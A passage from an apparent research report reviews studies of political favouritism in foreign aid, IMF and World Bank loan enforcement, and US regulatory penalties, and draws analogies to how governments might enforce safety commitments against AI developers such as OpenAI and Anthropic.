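Donors cut economic aid in response to abuse in nearly all of the 84 alternative models in Nielsen's appendix. The evidence that allies are protected is weaker than he suggests in calling it "quite robust". The effect could no longer be distinguished from chance when he calculated the margin of error differently. It was also unclear when he filled in missing data with statistical estimates, and alliances hardly mattered in a model that removed all permanent differences between pairs of countries. Nielsen has reason to prefer his main model, since some of the alternatives handle the many zeros in the data badly. But UN voting is firmer evidence that donors treat friends leniently, because it still mattered in the model where alliances hardly did.

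The effect of publicity is the least certain of the main results, partly because publicity is hard to measure. Nielsen read a random sample of 400 of the articles he had counted, and only 240 mentioned abuses in the country concerned. A count of *New York Times* articles is also a rough guide to what voters in Japan or Norway read. Random errors like these usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so the true effect of publicity could be larger than his estimate, but it could also be zero.

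### Why the pattern cannot prove a motive

Nielsen couldn't assign alliances or newspaper coverage at random, so countries that differ in these ways may differ in others too. For example, an ally fighting an insurgency might torture more prisoners and need more aid in the same year. A donor that sent more money could be responding to the war rather than excusing the torture. His model includes whether a country was at war, but not how badly the war was going.

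Aid decisions may also cause the conditions that seem to explain them. Some governments trade their UN votes for aid, so generous aid may produce the friendship that appears to protect them. A public debate about cutting a dictator's aid generates articles about his abuses, which makes the coverage look like the cause of the cut. Nielsen reduced this problem by comparing each year's aid with the previous year's conditions, but these debates can last for years, so the earlier coverage may still result from them.

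A government's friendship with donors may even affect how its abuses are recorded. The index draws on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. Heinrich and colleagues, whose study of voters comes next, cite evidence that the State Department softened its reports on allies and that some administrations influenced American newspapers to give allies' abuses less coverage. If that evidence is right, some of the abuses that donors overlooked never entered the data, and Nielsen's estimates understate the favouritism.

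Even if alliances were proven to affect punishment, the motive would remain unclear. Officials might want to protect a useful partner, believe that private pressure works better on a friend, or worry that a worse government would take over. Reasons for cutting aid can also accumulate, as they did with Sudan. The United States gave Sudan an average of $150 million a year between 1980 and 1987. It first cut this aid in 1988, because Sudan had fallen behind on its debts. After a coup in 1989, Washington added military dictatorship to its reasons, then support for terrorism, and by 1997 President Clinton was also citing slavery and attempts to destabilise neighbouring countries. The amounts of aid don't show which of these reasons mattered most.

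Internal documents would be better evidence of motive. Researchers can also look for ties that change for reasons unrelated to a country's conduct, such as temporary seats on the UN Security Council.

### What voters want punished

Nielsen argues that publicity matters because voters dislike paying for repression and politicians cut aid when voters hear about it. Heinrich, Kobayashi and Long (2018), in *Voters Get What They Want (When They Pay Attention)*, countered that voters also like what aid buys, such as military cooperation and access to markets, and will put up with abuse by a useful partner.

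They tested this on 1,414 Americans recruited online in September 2015. Everyone read that the US government planned to give between $25 million and $75 million to a regime that "widely imprisons and tortures" members of a minority. Some also read that the aid secured cooperation vital to American security, and others read that it served vital economic interests.

People may not like to admit that they would fund torturers, so the researchers told each person to flip a coin in private and answer the question about aid only if it landed on tails. On heads, the person used the same four answer buttons to give the quarter of the year they were born in. Nobody could tell which question an individual had answered. But the researchers knew roughly how birthdays are spread over the year, so they could subtract the expected number of birthday answers from the total for each button.

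When the aid brought no benefit to the United States, an estimated 70% of people strongly opposed it. Strong opposition fell to 46% when the aid served national security, and the economic argument had a similar effect. Most people still opposed the aid, but less strongly. The amount of money made hardly any difference.

The researchers then looked at whether American aid followed these preferences, using much of Nielsen's data. They scored each recipient's importance to the United States on two scales, one based on American troops and the recipient's other alliances, and the other on trade and whether the recipient's currency was tied to the dollar. They also split the countries into two groups by how often the *New York Times* mentioned their leaders.

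Among heavily covered countries, a one-point increase in abuse cut aid to the least important countries by 14% on the economic scale and 18% on the security scale. Aid to the most important countries rose by an estimated 26% and 35%, respectively, but these estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. Among countries with little coverage, abuse had no clear effect on aid, whether or not the country was important.

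Nielsen's model assumes that press coverage affects allies and other countries equally, because it has no term that would let the effect differ. His estimates imply that about 55 articles a year would cancel an ally's protection and leave it with roughly the same aid cut as an unallied country that the press ignores. Heinrich and colleagues let the effect differ and found that coverage reduced aid to abusers that were unimportant to the donor, but not to useful ones. If they are right, coverage won't lead to aid cuts for an ally as long as the donor's voters also value the relationship.

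Their evidence is thinner than Nielsen's, covering a single donor and fewer than 750 observations in each comparison. When importance is measured economically, the estimate for little-covered countries is so imprecise that importance might protect them as much as it protects widely covered ones. And when the researchers used Nielsen's measure of coverage, which is based on articles about human rights, they found that the United States cut aid to unimportant abusers even when the press ignored them. They suggest that people had heard about the abuses elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that officials sometimes punish abuse without pressure from voters.

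Other studies also disagree about voters. According to Heinrich and colleagues, a 2015 experiment by Allendoerfer gave little support to the idea that people trade their principles for benefits. She named a real country, Chad, and didn't use a coin flip to hide people's answers. Naming a country makes the experiment more realistic, but people's answers may reflect what they already think of that country.

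Researchers agree more about governments. Heinrich and colleagues list three studies from 2015 and 2016, by Esarey and DeMeritt, Farris and Meernik, and Sandlin, that also suggest donors spare important partners. Terman and Byun (2022), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, found a subtler kind of favouritism in UN members' reviews of each other's human rights records. Governments criticised their rivals on sensitive subjects such as torture and raised safer ones with their friends. Counting criticisms would miss this, because governments criticise their friends too.

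### Closeness can also attract punishment

Governments can withdraw more than aid. *Are All Dictators Equal?* (von Soest and Wahman, 2013), a working paper from the German Institute of Global and Area Studies (GIGA), covers all kinds of sanctions that the United States and the EU imposed on authoritarian governments between 1990 and 2010, provided they aimed at least partly to improve democracy or human rights.

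Governments that were less democratic, or becoming less democratic, were more likely to face these sanctions, but some of the most repressive, such as Saudi Arabia, never faced any. Von Soest and Wahman argue that Western leaders choose weak targets because a sanction that fails makes them look incompetent at home. American sanctions were more common against countries with low incomes or high inflation, and European ones against governments facing mass protests.

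Some of these effects are smaller than they sound. Going from the lowest to the highest inflation in the data raised the chance of American sanctions by 60 percentage points, but a more typical difference in inflation raised it by only 0.1 percentage points. The large figure comes from a few countries with extremely high inflation.

One result seems to contradict Nielsen. Countries that belonged to more of the same international organisations as the United States or the EU were more likely to face sanctions. The yearly chance was almost 10 percentage points higher for countries that shared the most organisations with the United States than for those that shared the fewest. For the EU, the difference was about 4 points. Von Soest and Wahman explain that a government with many such ties has more to lose if the West withdraws its support. Western leaders also look bad at home if they ignore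 abuses by an official partner.

The two studies are compatible if donors spare partners whose bases or votes they need and punish partners that depend on the donor. Shared membership of an organisation is a poor measure of whether a donor needs a partner, and von Soest and Wahman didn't include military alliances in their model.

Pakistan had ties of both kinds. When General Musharraf overthrew the elected government in October 1999, American law required the government to cut off aid to any country whose elected leader had been removed in a military coup. The Clinton administration invoked the law three days later but did nothing more, partly because the two countries' armed forces and intelligence services had worked together for years. In September 2001, when the United States wanted Pakistan's help after the 9/11 attacks, President Bush lifted separate sanctions over its nuclear tests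 but left those over the coup in place. The law thus ensured that the United States punished a useful partner to some extent, and their history of cooperation seems to have limited the punishment.

### Punishing as a group, and rewarding signatures

Governments may also punish more readily when they act together. *The Cost of Shame* (Lebovic and Voeten, 2009) found that after the UN's Commission on Human Rights condemned a country, lending by multilateral bodies, especially the World Bank, fell considerably, but aid that governments gave directly did not. According to Nielsen, Lebovic and Voeten's explanation is that powerful member states pressed the multilateral agencies to withdraw money but were unwilling to impose further cuts themselves.

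A government that acts through an institution can punish a country with less damage to relations between the two. But Lebovic and Voeten used total direct aid, which would hide cuts to economic aid if other kinds stayed the same. They also measured the response to a UN condemnation, while Nielsen measured the response to abuse whether or not the UN condemned it, so his results don't refute theirs.

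Nielsen and Simmons, in *Rewards for Ratification* (2015), found almost no evidence that governments are rewarded for ratifying human rights treaties, despite the common belief that they ratify to get something in return. They studied two treaties, one on civil and political rights and one against torture, and an optional addition to each that lets individuals complain to a UN committee. They checked whether countries that accepted these received more aid, more trade and investment agreements, or more praise from the United States, the EU and Amnesty International.

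One reason may be that donors can look at what a government does. When the US Congress restricted aid to severe abusers, it commissioned detailed reports on each country's conduct instead of relying on signatures. Nielsen and Simmons point out that governments could still ratify in the hope of a reward. If none came, they argue, other governments should eventually notice and stop expecting one. They tested for a general pattern, so their result doesn't rule out rewards in individual cases.

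### What carries over to AI developers

The closest counterparts in AI enforcement are these:

| Foreign aid | AI developers | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Military alliance | Military contracts, large donations | A developer can be close to one enforcer and far from another |
| Voting with the donor at the UN | Supporting the official's position on AI laws | There are far fewer positions to compare |
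| Abuse that hurts the donor or its allies | An incident that affects the enforcer's own agency or supporters | The damage may also be a legitimate reason to act |
| Articles about abuses | Articles about a broken safety commitment | Developers often supply the news themselves |
| Cut in economic aid | Lost contract, or a fine | A fine needs proof of a violation |
| Index of abuses | None yet | Audits mostly measure what developers disclose |

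UN voting was a more reliable measure of friendship than alliances. This suggests that shared policy aims may be a better measure of closeness between AI developers and officials than contracts or donations. A researcher could record how often each developer took the same side as an official on proposed AI laws. By this measure, Anthropic would probably be closer to California's attorney general than OpenAI would.

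Dependence also affects who is punished. A poor country usually needs its donor more than the donor needs it, but with AI the government is often the more dependent side. The US government buys advanced AI from a handful of developers and can't easily replace them, which gives a frontier developer more protection than most aid recipients have. OpenAI, however, needed California's consent to restructure in 2025, which gave the state both leverage and a reason to fear blame. The ties that attracted sanctions in von Soest and Wahman's study were similar in both respects.

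The aid studies' finding that governments pick weak targets doesn't seem to fit AI so far. State, federal and European officials all began with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the strongest AI companies. They may have done so despite the companies' strength because the incidents were serious.

The aid studies support two different predictions about publicity. If Nielsen is right, heavy coverage of a broken commitment makes a sanction more likely for any developer, but if Heinrich and colleagues are right, coverage may do little against a developer that voters see as important to jobs or national security. California's suit against OpenAI fits the first prediction better, since the company is valuable to the state and the Hugging Face attack was widely covered. But voters may also be less forgiving of AI developers than of foreign regimes, because a careless developer can harm the voters themselves,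 while the people a foreign regime tortures live far away.

Losing aid is most like losing a government contract, because in both cases the payer can stop paying without proving a violation. Among the AI cases, the aid studies therefore apply best to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and xAI.

The findings on aid apply less well to fines, because a developer can contest a fine in court, while aid recipients have no court that can order a donor to pay them. Courts limit how far an official can go against a company he dislikes, but an attorney general can decline to open a case against a company he likes as freely as a donor can leave aid unchanged. Favouritism of the kind Nielsen found is therefore more likely to appear in the cases that officials never bring. A legal duty to act, like the one that cut off aid to Pakistan, would narrow that freedom. SB 53 lets the attorney general sue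 over a violation but doesn't require it.

Nielsen found selectivity by separating economic from social aid, and much of it was in how much donors cut aid rather than whether they cut it. A study of AI enforcement would therefore need to compare the kind and size of official steps as well as their number, including how many questions a developer had to answer, how much time it was given, and whether it faced a fine or only a warning. Donors' reluctance to cut social aid also suggests that officials will prefer fines to taking a model off the market, because a fine doesn't take the model away from people who rely on it.

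A state official who is reluctant to confront a useful developer alone might join a letter with a dozen colleagues, much as aid donors left punishment to the World Bank. If treaties are any guide, developers will gain little by signing a code or an accord. The European Commission's first requests for information fit that pattern, since they showed no visible benefit for signatories of its Code.

The greatest difference between foreign aid and AI enforcement is the number of cases. Nielsen's estimate for press coverage uses 41,935 observations, and in many of his alternative models it was still too weak to rule out chance. By December 2026, one state had sued one developer over its AI agents.

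## How the IMF and the World Bank enforce loan conditions

Governments that borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Bank often have to promise economic reforms. They agree to the conditions in writing, officials check compliance on set dates, and the lender can stop paying if a government doesn't meet a condition. The aid Nielsen studied rarely has such exact terms, so loan conditions are a closer match for AI developers' safety commitments. With loans, researchers can also study separately whether a lender punishes a violation and how long the punishment lasts.

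The IMF lends mainly to countries that are running short of foreign currency, while the World Bank lends for development. Member governments own both institutions, and their votes depend largely on how much they have paid in. The United States has the most votes in each.

### From a missed condition to a waiver

The IMF pays out its loans in instalments and usually reviews the conditions every quarter. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2013) describes three types of condition. "Prior actions" are steps that a government must take before the first payment. "Performance criteria" are targets, such as a limit on the budget deficit, that it must meet to keep receiving money. "Structural benchmarks" are reforms that are harder to measure, such as passing a banking law by a certain date. If a government misses a benchmark, the IMF decides whether the failure is serious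 enough to stop payment.

Missing a performance criterion has more predictable consequences. The political scientist Randall Stone explains in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004) that the IMF usually suspends payments automatically, without discussion among its senior managers or Executive Board, which represents the member governments. But the Board must approve any new payments, and it can relax the conditions to help the country qualify.

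The Board can also grant a waiver, which releases the money even though the government missed its target. Under the IMF's guidelines, the Board should do this only if it believes the programme will still succeed, either because the miss was small or temporary or because the government has corrected it. Suppose a government promised to keep its deficit below 4% of national income. The Board would probably grant a waiver for a deficit of 4.1%. If the deficit reached 7% because the government had raised civil servants' pay, the Board would normally want spending cuts first.

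Stone cites a survey by IMF researchers which found that 70% of programmes in the 1990s were suspended at some point because the borrower hadn't complied. Because suspensions are common, favouritism is more likely to show in how soon lending resumes than in whether it stops.

### How long African countries stayed suspended

Stone studied 53 African countries month by month from 1990 to 2000. He measured their ties to the United States, Britain and France by how much aid they received, how similarly they voted in the United Nations, and whether they belonged to the Commonwealth or the CFA franc zone. Both groups consist mostly of former colonies, and members of the CFA franc zone share a currency that France guarantees.

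Falling central bank reserves, which IMF programmes often try to prevent, made a suspension more likely. But once he controlled for short-term debt, none of the usual IMF targets he measured explained how long a suspension lasted. Political ties explained it better:

| Tie | Comparison | Best estimate of the difference | Smallest difference within the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aid | Most aid against least | Under 6 months against almost 24 | 4.7 months |
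| CFA franc zone | Members against countries in neither group | Almost 17 months shorter | 6 months |
| Commonwealth | Members against countries in neither group | 12 months shorter | 2 weeks |
| UN votes | Most like France against least | Not reported | Over 7 months |

The figure for US aid depends heavily on Egypt, which received about $2 billion a year in the early 1990s, when the sample average was $32 million. An increase of one standard deviation in US aid shortened a suspension by anywhere from less than one month to 3.5 months. Results for the other measures of ties to the United States and Britain were also mixed. Neither British aid nor voting with the United States made a clear difference.

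Members of the CFA zone might have returned to good standing sooner because a shared currency forces governments to manage their economies more carefully. Stone replies that careful governments should also have gone longer before being suspended, and CFA members didn't. The zone's devaluation in January 1994 could also explain the faster return. The IMF had wanted it for years, and most members had new programmes within months. Stone's model includes recent exchange-rate changes, but that may not fully account for a devaluation that so many countries made at once.

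Individual cases fit the political explanation. Pakistan lost access to IMF loans after testing nuclear weapons and regained it in 2001, when it agreed to help the United States against the Taliban. Stone writes that its economic management remained poor throughout.

### World Bank payments to friends of the United States

The World Bank made structural adjustment loans in return for economic reforms, but it had a reputation for enforcing those conditions weakly. The economist Ravi Kanbur could find no explanation other than pressure from the United States and France for the Bank's repeated payments to Zaire and Senegal in the 1980s and early 1990s. Christopher Kilby's *The political economy of conditionality* (2009) tested whether such pressure was common, using data on 97 countries that had these loans between 1984 and 2005.

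His measure of friendship uses a list of UN votes that the US State Department considered important. A country counted as a friend if, in the previous year, it had agreed with the United States more often on those votes than on all votes. For example, a country that agreed with the United States on 40% of the important votes and 25% of all votes would count as a friend. The measure is meant to identify governments that make concessions to the United States on important votes, whatever their usual views.

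The World Bank didn't publish enough data on individual loans for Kilby to check whether borrowers had met their conditions. He used inflation and changes in the exchange rate instead, because adjustment programmes typically aimed to lower inflation and often required a devaluation. When inflation was 20 percentage points higher, a country that wasn't a friend received about $16 million less, which is 13% of the $119 million received in a typical year. It also received less if it didn't devalue. Neither inflation nor devaluation made a clear difference to what friends received.

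This pattern appeared in both halves of the period, although from 1995 friends lost some money for failing to devalue. It disappeared in years when a country had no adjustment loan, which is good evidence that the pattern comes from enforcing loan conditions rather than from a general difference between friends and other countries.

But 87% of the 1,087 observations were of friends, so the estimates for all other countries rest on only about 140. A country with high inflation may also have met the conditions it signed. Kilby accepts that the Bank may have given friends easier conditions, though he doubts this could explain the whole difference.

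Later work suggests that the favouritism depends on American domestic politics. *Do domestic politics shape US influence in the World Bank* finds that Kilby's result comes from years of divided government, when the president's party didn't control both houses of Congress. Presumably a president who can't get Congress to fund a friendly government looks for other ways to help it. But government was unified in only about five of Kilby's 22 years, so there is much less evidence about those.

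Lenders can also favour a government by paying it sooner. Kersting and Kilby (2016), in *With a little help from my friends*, found that World Bank payments for investment projects sped up before competitive elections if the borrowing government was aligned with the United States, and slowed down if it wasn't. A study of only the total paid over a loan's life could miss this.

### Temporary seats on the Security Council

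Stone's and Kilby's measures of friendship have the same problem as Nielsen's, because UN votes and aid can result from favours as well as prompt them. Researchers therefore looked for a source of importance that doesn't depend on a country's economic conduct, and many chose membership of the UN Security Council.

Ten of the UN Security Council's 15 seats rotate among countries that serve two-year terms. The Council can authorise sanctions and military action, so a small country's vote suddenly becomes valuable when the country joins. The vote loses that value on a date fixed in advance, since rotating members can't serve two terms in a row.

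Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth*, compared the US aid each developing country received while on the Council with what it received at other times between 1946 and 2001. A seat raised aid by 59% on average. They also grouped the years into three by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Members received essentially no extra aid in the quietest years. In the most newsworthy years, their aid rose by nearly 170%, which would increase the sample average of $26 million to about $70 million.

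The timing makes a political explanation more convincing. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the Council. It rose in the election year, stayed higher during the term and then fell back almost to its old level. If the country had received more aid because it had become poorer or better known, the increase would probably not have ended with the term. Countries also campaign for seats years ahead, so they can't time their terms to coincide with a crisis.

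The size of the effect is much less certain than its timing. The 95% range around the 170% estimate runs from about 14% to over 500%. The estimate falls to about 110% when Kuziemko and Werker control for national income, which shrinks their dataset by more than a quarter.

International lenders also seem to favour Council members. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) used data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that members received more World Bank projects, but not larger loans. Kilby (2011) suggests that the Bank may do this by preparing members' projects faster. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) found that members were also more likely to be in an IMF loan programme.

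The IMF also sets fewer conditions for Council members. Dreher and colleagues (2013) examined IMF records of up to 314 loan agreements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Council members had about two and a half fewer conditions than the usual eight, a reduction of roughly 30%. The difference was clearest for prior actions and performance criteria, which have firmer consequences than structural benchmarks. However, these counts don't measure how demanding each condition is, and a single requirement to close a budget deficit may be harder to meet than five small reforms.

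### Where the natural experiment is weak

Countries are not chosen at random for the UN Security Council, since regional groups nominate candidates and each candidate needs two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly. African countries mostly take turns, which is fairly close to random selection. In Asia and Latin America, Japan and Brazil have won most often. About a fifth of elections are contested.

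*Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that countries that give more aid are more likely to win a seat. This can't easily explain why US aid goes up, because a country that has become rich enough to give aid would normally receive less of it. But such a country may also have a healthier economy and need fewer IMF conditions, which could look like favouritism. Comparing a country with itself over time accounts for lasting advantages such as size, but not for an improvement around the time of its election.

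A Council seat also differs from friendship with the United States, which has little reason to pay for a vote it can already count on. The extra money may therefore go to members whose votes are in doubt. These studies measure how much money countries receive or how many conditions they accept, not what happens after they miss a condition. The evidence on enforcement comes mainly from Stone and Kilby, whose measures of closeness are more open to other explanations. Still, a borrower with fewer conditions has less to violate, as does a developer with a vague safety framework.

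Publicity may affect how governments deliver these favours. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* examines Security Council votes from 1960 to 2015 and argues that the United States rewards countries directly when Americans view them favourably. When Americans are more sceptical, it uses the IMF, where voters are less likely to notice. If so, public attention can move favouritism to another institution without reducing it, and a researcher who looked only at US aid would wrongly conclude that publicity had reduced it.

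### Whether expected leniency leads to more violations

Leniency may encourage a favoured borrower to break its promises. Suppose overspending before an election is worth as much to a government as 12 months of IMF loans. The government will keep to its budget if it expects a 24-month suspension, but overspend if it has a powerful ally and expects only six months. A favoured government that does this four times has four suspensions on its record, while an ordinary government has none. Counting suspensions would wrongly suggest that the IMF treats the favoured government more harshly.

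Stone builds this idea into a model of repeated lending. The IMF would do better if it could commit to punishing every borrower equally, because then even important borrowers would keep their promises. But when an important country misses a target, the governments that control the IMF have an immediate reason to give in, such as keeping an ally stable. Important borrowers know this, so they are less likely to keep their promises.

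Stone's African data partly support the model. Countries that received a lot of US aid had shorter but more frequent suspensions. With 95% confidence, a country with no US aid would stay in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did when its aid was highest. Stone had found the same pattern of suspensions in post-communist countries in the 1990s, where the countries with the most US aid also had more erratic economic policies.

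The evidence is weaker for countries close to France and Britain. Their suspensions were also shorter, so the model predicts more frequent ones, but Stone found no clear effect on frequency. Aid itself may also weaken a government's discipline by reducing its need to balance its budget. Stone replies that French and British aid should then have the same effect, and it doesn't. His reply is fair, although no country in his sample received a share of another donor's aid close to Egypt's share of American aid.

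Dreher, Klasen and colleagues (2010) found that political influence made World Bank projects worse only in countries whose economies were already vulnerable. Well-run countries can apparently use money well even when they receive it for political reasons.

### The case for waivers

A borrower can miss a target through no fault of its own. A drought that ruins the harvest, for example, reduces tax revenue and increases the deficit even if the government spends only what it promised. Stopping the loan would punish the government for bad luck and force it to cut spending during a crisis. A lender that never granted waivers would treat this government the same as one that missed its target by spending money on an election campaign.

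Support from a powerful country can also be a sound reason to resume a loan sooner. The IMF normally wants assurance that a programme has enough money to succeed, and if France offers to cover part of a former colony's deficit, the programme has a better chance. This could explain some of the shorter suspensions in the CFA zone, though it doesn't explain why the amount of French aid made no clear difference.

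Lenders have reasons for leniency besides friendship. *IMF concern for reputation and conditional lending failure* lists some that earlier researchers had proposed. Staff may want to keep lending because it justifies their budget, or the IMF may make new loans so that a country can repay old ones. Stone points out that if staff were the problem, enforcement should be strictest in the countries that donor governments care about most, because those governments would watch closely, but he found the opposite.

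He also looked for signs that the IMF makes allowances for political difficulties. Democracies went at least nine months longer before a suspension than the least democratic countries, which could reflect gentler treatment or better policies. Suspensions were slightly shorter when an election was near. But governments in danger of falling had longer suspensions, which is evidence against such allowances.

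Another defence of leniency is that cutting off a fragile country could lead to a coup. Stone found no sign that coups were less likely while a country was in good standing with the IMF. Elected cabinets did last at least four months longer when their programmes were on track. The loans may have helped them survive, or stable governments may find it easier to meet their targets. If the loans do help, politicians have a strong reason to ask a powerful ally to get them restored.

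None of this shows how often waivers are genuine responses to bad luck. Kilby controlled for wars and deaths from natural disasters, and still found that friends of the United States received more lenient treatment. But he didn't control for changes in the price of a country's main export, which can ruin a budget without a war or natural disaster. A better test would compare how quickly the Board forgave countries with and without powerful friends when they missed the same target after the same fall in export prices.

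## Studies of regulators that police companies

Companies have more legal protection than governments that miss a loan condition, but several studies of American regulators find that companies with political ties receive fewer or smaller penalties. Findings are more mixed on whether officials also investigate these companies less.

### Donors and the stock market regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices companies that sell shares to the American public. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) compared companies by their long-term political contributions and lobbying. Connected companies were less likely to face an SEC enforcement action, and those that did paid lower penalties. Contributions helped most when they went to politicians well placed to put pressure on the SEC. This supports the explanation that political influence protected these companies,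 because if donors were simply better run, it shouldn't matter much which politicians they gave to.

But connected companies may break fewer rules or have better lawyers. Executives who expect trouble may also donate to protect themselves. In that case donors would have more violations than other companies, and Correia's comparison would understate how much their donations helped.

Frank Yu and Xiaoyun Yu addressed part of this problem in 2011 by studying frauds that eventually came to light. Companies that lobbied escaped detection for 117 days longer on average than those that didn't, and were 38% less likely to be caught by regulators. It remains unclear whether companies that lobby also hide their frauds better.

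Milder forms of oversight show a different pattern. SEC staff regularly review companies' filings and send comment letters that ask for explanations or corrections. In *Is the SEC captured?*, Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017) found that politically connected companies got more of these reviews, and that their reviews covered more issues and involved more senior staff. They consider this inconsistent with the idea that companies have captured the SEC.

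Both findings could be true. Officials may settle a connected company's problems by letter and save penalties for others, or senior staff may step in because a mistake with such a company would have serious consequences. Either way, counting letters would lead to the opposite conclusion from counting fines, even for the same regulator. The record of AI enforcement so far consists mostly of letters, subpoenas and requests for information, so it could mislead in the same way.

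Pandey and his co-authors found that the SEC treats companies differently depending on the companies' political ideology when it investigates fraud, insider trading and other violations. According to Simon Business School's *Partisan regulatory actions*, lawyers at SEC offices that brought more partisan cases were more likely to be promoted. They may have pursued those cases to please the SEC's leaders, although those offices might also be more productive in other ways. If career incentives do matter, new leaders could change whom an agency investigates without anyone giving an order.

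### Close elections and air pollution fines

*Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021) uses close races for Congress to approximate assigning political connections to companies at random. It compares companies whose political committees had backed candidates who won by less than five percentage points with companies whose committees had backed candidates who lost by less than five points. The two groups should be similar, since neither could predict the result. Donors as a whole gave about half of their money in these races to each side.

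The data cover 4,805 company-years (one company in one year) between 1980 and 2010. For each company, the researchers calculated what share of the candidates it backed in close races won. They looked at how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state officials enforced the Clean Air Act against the company the following year.

Companies that backed more winning candidates faced as many investigations as other companies, but they received fewer penalties and paid less. Raising the share of winners by about 33 percentage points (one standard deviation) reduced total fines by roughly 4.4%. The same estimate implies that a company whose candidates all won would pay about 13% less than one whose candidates all lost. The 95% range for that difference runs from almost nothing to 24%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

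The percentages are also rough because at least three quarters of the company-years had no penalty. Zero has no logarithm, so a researcher who uses logarithms must first add a number to each amount. The resulting percentages mix companies that avoided a fine with companies that paid a smaller one, and they depend partly on whether the fines are measured in dollars or thousands of dollars.

Heitz and colleagues used readings from air monitors within two miles of companies' plants to check whether connected companies paid less because they polluted less. They found no clear difference in six of seven pollution measures, and weak evidence that carbon monoxide was slightly higher near connected companies' plants. Most studies of enforcement lack such an independent measure of violations, although a monitor two miles away also picks up pollution from traffic and other factories.

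Other results fit the idea that politicians intervene for their supporters:

- Fines fell more when the winners had seniority or sat on committees that oversee the EPA or set its budget.
- They also fell more for large donors and for companies based in the winner's state.
- When a politician whom a company had supported lost office, the company's penalties went up again.

Heitz and colleagues conclude that ties to Republicans helped and ties to Democrats didn't, but their estimates are less clear. The estimated reduction in total fines was slightly larger for Democratic winners (0.174 on the logarithmic scale) than for Republican ones (0.163), but the Democratic estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. A larger sample might show that the party makes no difference.

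The main rival explanation is that companies give to candidates who favour business. When such a candidate wins, officials may go easier on every company in the area, including those that gave nothing. The donation would then reflect the winner's views rather than cause the leniency. Comparing donors with non-donors in the same district after the same election would help to distinguish the two explanations.

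### Companies that look ready to fight

Political spending may help a company even if it wins no allies. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that companies spend partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight an unfavourable decision politically. A regulator that expects a long and expensive fight will look for an easier case.

One study compared Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspection records for 63 privately operated nuclear power plants with the political spending of their parent companies. Plants owned by large donors complied less than those owned by small donors, yet inspectors monitored them less. Good management of inspectors' time would hardly explain this, since it would mean less monitoring for plants with clean records. Larger parent companies might both donate more and run older or more complicated plants, which could explain the poorer compliance but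 not the lighter monitoring.

The study concerns inspections, so it doesn't show whether large donors also paid smaller penalties. But it suggests that donations can signal a company's readiness to fight as well as its friendship. In the simple model of an enforcer's choice used earlier, the political damage of hurting a friend (K) protects friendly companies, and the cost of the case (C) protects companies that look ready to fight. An AI developer that spends heavily against an attorney general's preferred laws could therefore gain some protection from enforcement by that attorney general.

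Gordon and Hafer also predicted that companies with publicly visible problems would cut their political spending, and found qualified support. Presumably such a company gains less from looking tough, because the regulator will have to act anyway. A researcher who measured donations only after a scandal could then mistake a company with strong political ties for one with weak ties.

### Legislators who protect local companies

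Politicians may also defend a company because enforcement against it would cost them votes. In *Politician Careers and SEC enforcement against financial misconduct*, Mehta and Zhao (2020) found that members of the congressional committees that oversee the SEC were 31% more likely to lose a re-election campaign after a local company faced SEC enforcement. If that is a relative increase, a member with a 10% chance of losing would have about a 13% chance after such a case.

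The SEC seems to take these members' position into account. Mehta and Zhao found that companies in the members' districts were less likely to face enforcement actions than other companies, and received smaller penalties when they did. The timing of the SEC's announcements around the members' elections also looked opportunistic. This timing is useful evidence because there is no obvious reason for a company's conduct to follow the electoral calendar. The comparison between districts is weaker evidence. Members often seek seats on committees that matter to their local industries, so the companies in their districts may differ from companies elsewhere.

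*Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) argues that governments may influence regulators on behalf of voters, even when a company has no connections. A politician who shields a local employer, for example, may be doing what voters want. This is an objection to the research on donations, which attributes political influence over the SEC to companies' connections. Heitz and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Gulen and Myers, which found that the EPA didn't enforce the Clean Water Act uniformly in battleground states, where a few votes can decide a presidential election.

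The close-election study partly answers the objection. A local plant employs the same voters whichever candidate wins, so concern for jobs alone shouldn't make its fines depend on whether the candidate it backed won. Local interests and donations probably both affect fines.

| Study | Companies compared | Monitoring and investigations | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correia | Companies with and without long-term contributions and lobbying | – | Fewer SEC actions and lower penalties for connected companies |
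| Heese, Khan and Ramanna | Companies with and without political connections | More SEC reviews of connected companies | – |
| Heitz and colleagues | Backers of narrow winners and of narrow losers | No clear difference | Fewer, and about 4.4% lower for each standard deviation |
| Gordon and Hafer | Large and small donors among owners of 63 nuclear plants | Less monitoring of large donors | – |
| Mehta and Zhao | Companies in and outside the districts of the SEC's overseers | – | Fewer SEC actions and smaller penalties in those districts |

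California sued OpenAI despite local interest, but the studies describe averages across many companies. A single case can easily differ from the average, especially when the incident was as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Press coverage that makes regulators act

Publicity could increase the number of sanctions by pushing officials to act on violations, or reduce it by making companies obey the rules for fear of bad news. Confusing these opposite effects leads to mistakes.

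News reports can directly trigger official inspections. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in 29 US states, inspects some sites after "referrals", a category that includes allegations in the media. Journalists also find misconduct that regulators miss. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) traced how 216 frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. The media uncovered 13% of them and the SEC 7%. When a newspaper finds a fraud first, however, the SEC may later bring a case because of the new information rather than public pressure.

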